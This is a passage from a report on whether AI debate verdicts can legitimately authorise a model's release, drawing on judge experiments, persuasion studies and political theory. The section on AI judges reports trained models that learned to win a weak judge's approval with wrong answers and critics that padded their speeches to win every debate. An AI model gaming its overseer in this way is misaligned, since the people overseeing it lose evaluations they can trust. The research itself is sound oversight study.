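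The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new rhetoric, whereas in an ordinary debate the opponent could expose bad arguments. But the manipulations came from written instructions, and a system that had learned from thousands of verdicts might find more effective manipulations.

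The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the other judges did (48 per cent compared with 63 per cent). Spotting the manipulation may have protected them. But judges were asked about manipulation after they gave their verdict, so they may instead have looked harder for tricks in the case they had already rejected.

Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and only 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the truthful side spoke first in the same two of the four stories in every version, so perhaps those two stories were just easier.

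Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This is the study's most useful clue for a panel. Nobody has shown that telling people to look for such evidence would make them more accurate, but it would be easy to test.

Research on persuasion suggests why length and jargon might work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, human or AI persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI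 systems moved it by 4.6 points more. After hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made them write as slowly and briefly as people do. Without that limit, an AI persuader wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 claims under the limit. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at telling which persuaders had misled them, as their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of false claims.

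These conversations had no opposing debater, and the policy questions had no agreed correct answers, so a changed mind was not necessarily a mistake. The results are therefore more relevant to consultancy than to debate. They still give conveners a reason to limit how much each debater may write, and to check that neither makes more claims within that limit than the other can answer. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. That is little help to a panel that votes on the second afternoon, and a longer wait would weaken the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones.

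### AI judges

Training by debate takes far more verdicts than people could give, so developers would like weaker AI models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI verdicts on the same ten topics. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the better models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could confuse them.

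Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge, who could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models and scored judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Under the main prompts, adding the critic improved the score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

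In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objection as testimony. These judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this pattern is only a hypothesis, but it describes a familiar failure in committees. A panel member who notes that "the opposing debater raised concerns about the tests" gains much less from the debate than one who opens the test report.

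When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the first critique, AI judges did just as well. If the same were true of people, a panel with two days could read one good critique carefully instead of a long exchange.

A judge that decides a single debate well may still fail during training, when the debaters can adapt to it over many rounds. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge whether its answers were right. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training it alongside a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent when it was trained with an answer key.

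In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. They stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they admit that the limit also prevents the critic from explaining complicated errors. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a related problem in prover-estimator debate, where trained agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

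### Twelve readers of one transcript

Carro and colleagues tested whether a majority of judges would be more accurate than individual judges by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never met as a group, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident members raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Each increase amounts to two groups out of 72, so this is weak evidence for weighting votes by confidence.

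The general beliefs that most members started with mattered far more than the voting rule. Weighted voting gave the right answer in 86 per cent of the groups where most members started with a true belief, and in 44 per cent of those where most started with a false one.

An invented case shows why. Suppose three judges each have a 58 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

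0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 = 0.195 + 0.424 = 0.619.

Voting has raised their accuracy to about 62 per cent. Now suppose that a debater uses a trick that works on all three and lowers each judge's chance to 49 per cent. This is a drop of nine points, close to what Liu and colleagues measured. The same sum gives

0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.118 + 0.367 = 0.485.

The majority is now right 48.5 per cent of the time, less often than any one of its members. Voting magnifies any tendency the judges share, including a tendency to be wrong.

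Judges who read one transcript are not independent even if they never speak to one another. If their errors were independent, learning that one judge got a case wrong would tell us nothing about how the others did on it. But one judge's mistake suggests that something was wrong with the transcript. The truthful debater may have missed its best argument, or its opponent may have cited a study that does not exist, and everybody read the same pages. Separate rooms would stop the judges from copying each other, but would not remove this common cause. (Carro and colleagues' statistics treat readers of the same debate as independent if they had not yet talked, so they probably overstate the precision of the results.)

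To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all debates are clear, so each judge is right 86 per cent of the time, and half are misleading, so each is right only 30 per cent of the time. A judge's average is still 58 per cent, but adding more judges no longer helps:

| Each judge's chance of being right | One judge | Three judges | Twelve judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% in every debate | 58% | 62% | 71% |
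| 86% in clear debates, 30% in misleading ones | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| 49% in every debate | 49% | 48.5% | 47% |

(A coin breaks ties among the twelve.)

The release panel's eight-to-four vote also supports a different conclusion in the second row. If twelve independent judges are each right 58 per cent of the time, the vote multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.6. If debates are a mixture of clear and misleading ones, it divides those odds by about 3.6, because clear debates usually produce ten or eleven votes for the right answer, while misleading ones usually produce eight or nine for the wrong answer. An eight-to-four split would then suggest that the debate had misled the judges. These numbers are made up, but the panel cannot tell from its own vote which row describes its situation.

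One remedy is to give each member a separately produced debate on the same question. A misleading transcript would then affect one vote instead of twelve. If the transcripts did not share flaws, the majority's accuracy would return to the figure in the first row of the table. But they could easily share flaws if every debater relied on the same test results from the company.

Discussion, the traditional remedy, helped little in Carro and colleagues' experiments. In one, people who had read a debate talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

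Their AI panels show more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Carro and colleagues told each judge to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic, and gave one side a majority of one on each panel. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed five models, and their judges had different personas.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave in | Mistaken minority judges who came round |
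|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges in a correct minority were more likely to abandon the right answer than judges in a mistaken minority were to adopt it. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed, although the reversal is statistically clear only for panels of seven, and it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas caused it. Requiring three uniform judges to agree did the most damage, lowering the panel's accuracy from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent when the majority started out correct.

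These judges were AIs, and human minorities may be more stubborn or more timid. But the results are a reason for the conveners of a release panel to record a secret vote before any discussion. If the four dissenters had noticed a real flaw, the record would show how many people saw it before the majority tried to change their minds.

### How accurate a legitimate panel must be

If legitimacy requires only that a panel decide better than chance, the experiments suggest that a panel of ordinary people reading an unmanipulated debate can meet that requirement on factual questions. They also suggest that a shared misconception or modest rhetorical skill on the wrong side may be enough to push the members' accuracy below 50 per cent.

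There is a good argument for keeping the accuracy requirement low. If a procedure had to be right 99 per cent of the time before anyone owed it respect, most public decisions would lack authority, and people would go back to acting on their own opinions, which are often no better. That level of accuracy would also be hard to confirm. A panel would have to judge about 300 test cases without an error to establish with 95 per cent confidence that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and Carro and colleagues had only 72 group verdicts. Such trials also could not test the moral part of a release decision.

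But in Estlund's theory, doing better than chance is only a minimum requirement, and his own example, the criminal jury, treats some errors as worse than others. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they regard convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that nobody can withdraw after release.

A short calculation shows how much more this demands. Let u be the chance that a model reaching the panel is unsafe, and let a be the panel's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for safe and unsafe models. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. Out of all the models it sees, the panel wrongly approves a share u(1 − a) and rightly approves a share (1 − u)a. Its approval is a good enough reason to release only if the benefit of the right approvals outweighs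 the harm of the wrong ones:

(1 − u)a > L × u(1 − a), or equivalently a / (1 − a) > L × u / (1 − u).

If one model in ten is unsafe, the requirements are as follows:

| Releasing an unsafe model is worse by a factor of | Accuracy the panel needs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% |

In the invented case, the majority vote of the three independent judges is right 62 per cent of the time, which is good enough for the first row but falls far short of the second. Stricter voting rules don't solve this. If each judge is right 58 per cent of the time, eight independent judges would have to vote unanimously for release to provide as much evidence as the second row requires. They would do so for a safe model only 1.3 per cent of the time, so the panel would meet the standard by refusing to release nearly every model.

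The company and the resident will disagree about L, and the formula cannot settle their disagreement. But it shows that a single accuracy threshold for legitimacy makes little sense, because the accuracy a panel needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. The same twelve people might be accurate enough to approve a month's trial with a few thousand users, which the company can stop, but not to approve publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone could copy them and nobody could get them back.

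## Why a debate verdict is not yet permission to act

Suppose the release panel has proved accurate enough for this decision. An outside body supplied the debaters, panels like this one did well on past models, and nobody doubts that the eight-to-four vote is good evidence. The company still needs permission to release a model that will affect millions of people.

In the theory of debate, a verdict is much narrower than permission to act. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, the judge decides only whether the transcript proves the answer. Like a mathematician who accepts a proof, the judge does not authorise anyone to act, whereas the panel's "yes" puts a product on sale.

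### Deliberation, trials and debates

Debate and deliberation both consist of an exchange of reasons, but they differ in nearly every other respect, and in some ways debate is closer to a trial. Defenders of the panel therefore may not be able to claim deliberation's legitimacy for debate on the basis of that similarity alone.

| | Deliberation among equals | Criminal trial | AI debate before the panel |
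|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The people who will live with the result | Lawyers for each side | Two AI systems that represent nobody |
| Why they take their side | They believe in it or stand to gain from it | It is their job | The conveners assigned it |
| Whether they may change sides | Yes, and the discussion aims at this | The lawyers may not, but the defendant can plead guilty | No, because a debater that concedes loses |
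| Who decides | The speakers themselves | Outsiders with no interest in the case | Twelve listeners, who need not reply to anything they hear |
| What they decide | Whatever any participant puts on the agenda | Whether the prosecution has proved a charge that the law defines | A question that somebody else wrote |
| What the losers can do next | Reopen the discussion | Appeal | Nothing, unless the conveners allow it |

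It matters that nobody in the debate can change their mind. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) thinks deliberation can empower the weaker side because the stronger side has to put its own views at risk. She imagines a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if the mother is certain that he is wrong, she owes him a justification that takes his objections seriously. If she instead forbids him to eat a vegan diet, the same conversation may end with her giving way. In the release debate, the company is the stronger side, and it puts none of its views at risk. The panel's members may change their minds, but they can also ignore an argument they dislike without being asked about it.

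Some of these complaints would also apply to criminal trials. A defence lawyer argues for whoever hires her, is not punished if her client is convicted, and does not tell the court when she thinks the prosecution has a point. Hardly anyone thinks this makes criminal trials illegitimate.

### The case for an official opponent

The political theorist Bernard Manin defends adversarial debate in an essay in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (2017), edited by Fishkin and Mansbridge. He argues that theorists of deliberation now emphasize mutual discussion so much that they have forgotten an older model. When the Athenians debated how to punish the rebel city of Mytilene, the speakers Cleon and Diodotus addressed the assembly rather than trying to persuade each other, and the assembly deliberated. Twelve people listening to two AI debaters fit this model much better than Joshua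 Cohen's.

From the early fourth century BC, when someone proposed replacing a law, the Athenians even elected five citizens to defend the existing one before a board chosen by lot.

Manin doubts that freedom to criticise is enough, because people often don't use it. He imagines an assembly whose members come from every background but share a fear of some danger. If someone proposes stronger police powers, each member will find a new reason in favour, and few will look for drawbacks. A release panel could do the same if all twelve members hoped the model would shorten hospital waiting lists.

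People also tend to read evidence as support for what they already believe. In a classic experiment that Manin cites, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same documents, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. Groups do this more than individuals, partly because members dwell on information they all already have. John Stuart Mill praised the Catholic Church for listening to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. Manin replies that the Church also required someone to take that role.

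He gives further reasons for organising opposition. Ordinary citizens can follow a choice between two positions more easily than a choice among a dozen overlapping ones. A public debate brings together people who otherwise hear only their own side. It also shows respect for the minority, because they hear the reasons for a decision they must live with and the majority has to listen to the reasons against it.

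An AI debate offers several of these benefits easily. A debater has no colleagues to embarrass or promotion to lose, so conformity is less likely to keep it quiet. The realistic alternative may also be much worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once an AI system is in use, its overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, a setup known as consultancy. If the twelve would otherwise read only the company's own safety report, a debate is a clear improvement.

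Manin gives the winner of a debate no power. He proposes that foundations and similar bodies organise public debates on subjects such as nuclear energy, which would inform citizens and run alongside elections and parliaments. Each debate would cover a single issue, and speakers could defend their own interests only if they declared them and those interests were connected to the policy itself.

He also describes the "fairness doctrine", which required broadcasters to present opposing views on controversial issues until the United States abandoned it in 1987. Stations began to avoid controversy for fear of lawsuits, and the regulator never settled what counted as an opposing view. The release panel's conveners also have to settle this, because the alternative to releasing the model now could be never releasing it, testing it for another six months, or releasing it only to hospitals. If the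 debater against release has to defend the first of these, it may lose to an argument that would not have defeated the other two.

### What a court has

Manin distinguishes trials from political deliberation in a way that poses a problem for the panel. We demand impartiality from a judge, who settles a dispute between other people and is not affected by the ruling, but citizens deliberate about their own affairs, so it is unclear to whom they should be impartial.

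The panel does neither. Its members have a stake in the decision because they will live with the model too, and some may use it at work, but they are also deciding for millions of others. The resident who objects to the panel's vote can ask what law it applied, if it is a kind of court, or why she had no vote, if it is a kind of assembly.

A court can answer her because a legislature defined the offence before the trial began. Jurors can disagree about whether the defendant took the bicycle, but they cannot convict him under their own definitions of theft. The law also specifies who must prove what, and how convincingly. The panel has only the words "safe enough", which each member can interpret differently.

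The parties to a trial also have some control over their advocates. A defendant can tell his lawyer which defence to run and can usually dismiss her if she refuses. The resident cannot instruct the debater that opposes release. A debater trained to win will choose the objection most likely to persuade the judge, even if another matters more to the people at risk. The resident may care most about fraudsters who copy people's voices, but the debater will talk about leaked data if it predicts that this will win more votes.

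Courts can also compel a company to hand over documents, punish witnesses who lie, and correct mistakes on appeal. Conveners could gain some of these powers by contract. For example, they could refuse to hear a case until the company has given an outside body full access to its test results.

Juries usually don't give reasons for their verdicts, but they reach them after a public trial in which everyone can see the charge, the evidence and the judge's instructions on the law. Only a small part of the process is private. The comparison with juries therefore supports the panel, which also gives no reasons, less than it seems to.

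### Who wrote the question

Suppose both debaters agree that the company's current model leads to 20 serious voice-copying frauds per million conversations, and that the new model would lead to only 10. But the new model is much cheaper to run, and the company expects it to replace the old one and raise use from 2 million conversations a day to 20 million.

| Question | What the figures show | Answer |
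|---|---|---|
| Is it safer than its predecessor? | 10 frauds per million conversations, down from 20 | Yes |
| Will it cause fewer frauds than its predecessor? | 200 a day, up from 40 | No |
| Is it safe enough to release? | 200 frauds a day, to weigh against the benefits | It depends on the judge |

A panel could answer yes to the first question and no to the third on the same evidence. Even with perfectly honest debaters and a judge who never made a mistake, the answer to "Is it safer than its predecessor?" would still be yes, and the number of frauds would still rise fivefold. Debate can protect the panel from a false answer, but not from asking a question whose true answer doesn't settle what to do.

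Opponents of the release can also choose a question that favors their side, such as whether the model could contribute to a serious crime. It could, but so could a telephone, and that possibility alone is not enough reason to block the release.

The company will prefer the first question in the table. In Cohen's ideal, anyone may put an item on the agenda, and the conveners could likewise invite outsiders to propose other wordings before the debate starts. They could also hold a short debate about the wording, or ask the panel to answer several questions. A public body might choose better than the company, but it would need some standard for choosing.

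True statements can mislead even when everyone accepts the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce a correct verdict and accurate reports while letting a debater choose how the judge interprets the evidence, and that this interpretation may influence later judgments. In this case, "99.999 per cent of conversations lead to no fraud" and "200 people a day will be defrauded" describe the same model. A panel that has just heard the first description may be more relaxed about the company's next request.

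### How much harm, and to whom

Whether a model is "safe enough" is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Even if the forecast of 200 frauds a day is right, the panel still has to decide whether the model's benefits justify that much fraud, given who receives them and who bears the risk. For example, most of the victims might be elderly people who have never used the model, while its users save an hour a week.

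A single vote on "safe enough" can hide what the panel thinks about either part. Suppose the twelve members fall into three groups of four:

| Members | Will serious harm be frequent? | Would frequent serious harm be acceptable? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | No | No | Release |
| Four | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Four | Yes | No | Refuse |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 8 to 4** | **No, 8 to 4** | **Release, 8 to 4** |

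Most members think serious harm will be frequent, and most think frequent serious harm would be unacceptable. Together, those two views imply refusing release, yet most members vote for it, even though each member's views are consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can also occur among judges who agree on a result for incompatible reasons.

If the resident asks this panel why it approved the model, the panel can't give a reason that a majority of its members would accept. If the conveners had taken two votes and applied the results, the panel would have refused to approve the model. So the number of questions a panel votes on can determine the outcome, just as their wording can.

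Separate votes can commit a panel to a result that most of its members oppose, but they leave a record of what the panel believed. They also let different people answer different questions. For example, a panel that has done well in tests could estimate the number of frauds, and people with a public mandate could decide beforehand how many would be too many.

Facts and values cannot be completely separated, because somebody has to decide whether a "serious" fraud starts at $50 or $5,000. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) argues that any useful adviser has to select, prioritise and frame information, so good advice requires more than accuracy. He worries about "value imposition", in which the people who build a model determine, through its training, which considerations it treats as important.

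A debate can reveal this only if the debaters differ. If the same company built both and never thought of some effect as a harm, such as the loneliness of people who stop calling their friends, neither debater might mention it. The separation is still worth attempting, because once the conveners have written down the $5,000 threshold, the resident can object to it.

### Verdicts that nobody can follow

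So far the panel has understood what it heard. But suppose the debate about fraud depends on a statistical argument that even the three engineers can't follow, because the subject is hard or a debater has obfuscated it. The members accept the winner's figure because debates of this kind usually produce good figures. This is deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of its source, without understanding the reasons for it.

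Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument for rule by experts that David Estlund criticises:

1. There are standards for judging the results of public decisions that do not depend on the procedure used.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which results meet those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or main authority.
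4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with the people who know best.

Estlund can grant the first two premises, but the third commits the expert/boss fallacy. As Danaher reads him, people are also entitled to a justification in terms they can understand. Danaher adds that the people who know best need not be a permanent elite. The same problem arises whenever a group gets to decide because it supposedly knows more, even temporarily, and this includes a panel whose only qualification is a good record of accuracy.

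It also arises when the superior knowledge comes from software. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on such systems makes both harder.

He illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can find a particular book only by following the software's route. The panel is in a similar position because its members vote on the outcome after the debaters have chosen which evidence they see and in what order.

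Danaher thinks that when a decision is coercive, people must be able to examine the factors behind it, because they are moral equals. In his view, it is not enough for them to know that the system works, as the warehouse workers do. He is also sceptical about human review, because few citizens or judges could examine a complicated algorithm without experts to explain it, so they would end up deferring to the experts instead.

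Debate is meant to solve this problem. If it leads to a step that a layperson can check, Danaher's objection is much weaker, even though nobody on the panel has understood the whole argument. But if the panel members cannot check the decisive step, they are only choosing which system to believe.

Danaher does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms, which may be more accurate than people and, with care, less biased. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) suggests that software supporting democratic deliberation should perhaps use a simpler algorithm instead of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, whenever the simpler one can do the job even approximately. The exception is where legitimacy matters little, as in frequent, low-stakes decisions. Release decisions are rare and high-stakes, so the exception does not cover them,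 but no simple algorithm can argue about a model's safety. The rule could still cover part of the process. If the public limit is 100 frauds a day and the panel expects 200, a simple comparison is enough to show that the forecast exceeds the limit.

### What the panel would have to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. (He uses "legitimacy" only for the second and "authority" for the third; this report's definition of legitimacy covers both.) A good result answers only the first question. When power is used to govern and the stakes are high, Lazar also requires publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the right people are using the power in the right way.

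In Lazar's example, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You have no way of knowing whether she is a constable, and he concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you. The resident is in much the same position if she can't find out who appointed the twelve.

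Lazar does not ask anyone to explain every number inside an AI model. He asks for explanations of the decision process, and owes them mainly to the whole political community, not just to the people whom a particular decision affects. For the release panel, they would include:

- **The rule.** The panel should publish the standard it applied and the date on which it adopted that standard. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A later lawsuit revealed that it had averaged their incomes, a rule it had no business applying.
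- **The evidence.** People need to know which test results the debaters had, and which the company kept back.
- **Robustness.** The conveners could rerun the debate with the sides exchanged or with different debaters. If the verdict changes, the public should hear about it.
- **Responsibility.** Somebody chose the question, the debaters and the members, and those choices may have affected the result more than anything in the transcript.
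- **Authorisation.** There should be a traceable chain from the panel back to the public.

The transcript of the debate supplies only a little of this. It records what two systems argued, and perhaps which tests they cited.

A critic might answer that accuracy matters more, since most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in controlled trials, and that patients have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests largely match their own. Conveners can similarly test panels on older models, but they can do much less about the company's interest in a sale.

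None of the items on the list requires anyone to know a panel member's real motives. An institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it had and who authorised the decision, even if, as another critic might object, its members can't explain their own decisions because the reasons people give are often invented afterwards.

The company also cannot fill the gap with a good argument of its own. After the vote, its lawyers might write an excellent defence of the release that no panel member had considered. That defence could show that the release was justified, but not how the panel had used its power.

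### When deference is blind

Lafont would not accept even a well-documented panel if citizens had to defer to it blindly. She calls deference blind in the political sense when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself, given her own values and the relevant information. Ignorance alone does not make deference blind, so Lafont has no objection when a resident who knows nothing about AI follows the advice of a consumer group that shares her priorities.

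She does object to following a majority simply because it is likely to be right. Suppose a majority approves of gene editing in human embryos. It might think that the technique is harmless, or that it saves enough lives to justify making somebody bear the risk. Each reason commits a person to different views on other subjects. People who know only the verdict can obey it, but they can't fit it into the rest of what they believe, and "No one else can do this for you." The release vote has the same defect. If the resident hears only that "release" won, she does not know whether the panel expected fraud to be rare or considered it tolerable.

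Lafont makes a related point about small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of the public. When such a group splits, outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does. The resident therefore can't tell whether the majority or the four dissenters see things as she does.

Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that most deference is not blind, because people use their own judgment to decide whom to trust and how far. Passengers on a sinking ship follow the captain's orders because they judge that they need to coordinate and that the captain is the best person to coordinate them. Patients take their doctor's advice because they judge that the doctor knows more than they do. Goodin also sees nothing blind in a citizen abiding by majority decisions if she has read Estlund, thinks that majorities are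 the most likely to be correct, and cares about correctness above all. Lafont disagrees, because a correct decision might still go against the citizen's own interests and values.

Goodin has the better argument about facts. The resident and the company want different things, but accurate forecasts of fraud are useful to both, so a good forecasting record gives the resident a sound reason to rely on the panel. Lafont should be able to accept this, since she allows people to rely on others for information. Lafont's argument is much stronger on questions of value, because that record gives the resident no reason to think the panel will weigh an old man's savings against a user's convenience as she would.

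Goodin also limits his argument to people who find the reasons for deferring convincing. It does not justify demanding deference from anyone else, so it cannot give the panel authority over a resident who distrusts the debaters. She is also worse placed than the people in his examples. A patient can change doctors, but she can't choose another panel. Passengers on a sinking ship have no time to argue, whereas a company can usually delay a release by a month.

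He also notices that Lafont requires less than her language suggests. She requires only that people can contest a law and make somebody justify it publicly, not that everyone endorse every law. By that standard, the resident need not agree with the release, but someone must have a duty to answer her, and if the panel dissolves on the second afternoon, nobody is left to do so.

### Advisers who disagree in front of a parliament

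Špecián proposes keeping the adversarial debate but leaving the decision to an elected assembly. The assembly would first consult AI advisers, which could argue with one another or criticise their own recommendations. Only people would take part in the deliberation and vote that follow. Špecián also borrows an idea from Zeynep Pamuk, who studies how democracies use experts and recommends that expert bodies publish dissenting opinions. A dissent can show lay readers which parts of the advice depend on uncertain assumptions or value trade-offs.

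For the release decision, this would fix several defects in the panel's position. Voters chose the representatives and can remove them. Members who rely on an AI system's claim can expect colleagues to ask them to defend it in public. The debate would only advise the representatives, so the decision's authority would not have to come from it, and a majority could still vote for the side that lost the debate.

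Špecián is too optimistic about errors. He expects deliberation to catch most of the systematic ones, and thinks the rest will tend to be random and cancel out when several hundred representatives vote. But if the representatives all consult the same two or three models, their mistakes will be correlated. He recommends using several independently trained models, which helps only as far as the models differ. A busy assembly might also adopt the winning side of the debate without deliberating, which would give the decision a mandate without adding any reasons for it.

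Whoever decides, a debate on its own gives the public a winner and a collection of arguments. The arguments are real reasons, and some of them may be very good, but the debaters chose them in order to win, and the verdict does not show which ones the judges accepted. The judges have to supply that part. A panel that approved the release might write:

> We expect about 200 serious frauds a day, mostly against people who do not use the model. We accept this because we think its medical uses will prevent greater harm. The best argument against us was that a three-month delay would give banks time to prepare. We rejected it because the banks told us they would need two years.

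The resident might find this outrageous. But she could dispute the forecast, ask who gave the panel the right to trade her savings for somebody else's health, or find a bank that needs only three months.

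## AI systems that mediate deliberation or deliberate for people

Even a twelve-member panel that publishes its reasons has no seat for the resident who wants to dispute them. Millions of other people are in her position, too many to meet in one room, but some researchers hope that AI can include them in other ways. An AI mediator turns a group's opinions into a statement that the group can vote on or revise. An AI delegate deliberates in place of the person it represents. If either works, a decision to release a model could rest partly on what the affected public thinks, which a debate between two systems that represent nobody cannot provide.

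### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built and described in 2024. Its name refers to the philosopher whose ideal gives all affected people an equal say. Several of the same researchers explain and assess it in a later article, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Suppose five neighbours use it to discuss whether the company should release its new model:

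1. Each neighbour privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how much each neighbour would agree with each candidate, based on what that neighbour wrote. This produces a predicted ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading candidates.
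5. The neighbours rank these candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each neighbour writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements in response to the critiques, and the neighbours rank those too.
8. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the 2024 experiments, this took about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other wins. Suppose statement A supports full release, B supports a trial with a few thousand users, and C opposes any release. Two neighbours rank them A > B > C, two rank them C > B > A, and the fifth ranks them B > A > C. But the machine wrongly predicts A > B > C from the fifth neighbour's paragraph.

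| Comparison | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| **Overall winner** | **B** | **A** |

One mistake about one person has replaced a trial with a full release. The neighbours can correct the mistake when they vote if the machine shows them several leading candidates, but they may never see B if it shows them only its predicted winner.

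Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Among nine people, A might beat B by 7 votes to 2, B might beat C by 6 to 3, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins is as strong as the weakest win in it. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because A beats B directly with a strength of 7, while B beats A through C with a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

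Like an ordinary vote, the Schulze method does not protect a person with an overwhelming objection. In Estlund's table of four people and four options, it would also choose option B, since three of the four rank that option first. An earlier version of the system let designers choose other rules, such as selecting the statement with the highest total rating or the one with the highest minimum rating. If four people would rate a statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it 1, its total is 37. A statement that all five would rate 6 totals only 30, but it is better for the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues point out that both rules assume one person's rating means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

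### What the experiments found

The DeepMind team trained the machine with 2,110 people in the UK and studied groups of up to five. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and thought them more impartial. The machine wrote each statement in seconds rather than the minutes human mediators took. Statements it revised after critiques received more approval than the first versions, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The team replicated these findings with a demographically representative British sample.

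The simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the statements. A fairly small model trained on people's actual rankings also predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose model, so a convener could not expect the same results from an ordinary chatbot.

The first statements weighted opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would have about a fifth of the influence. The revised statements gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise. This extra weight would protect a person whose voice fraudsters are likely to copy, but it would equally reward someone who opposes every new technology. Tessler and colleagues note that designers can adjust the voting rule to favour minorities further, but the designers would then be settling a question about fairness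 that the group has not discussed.

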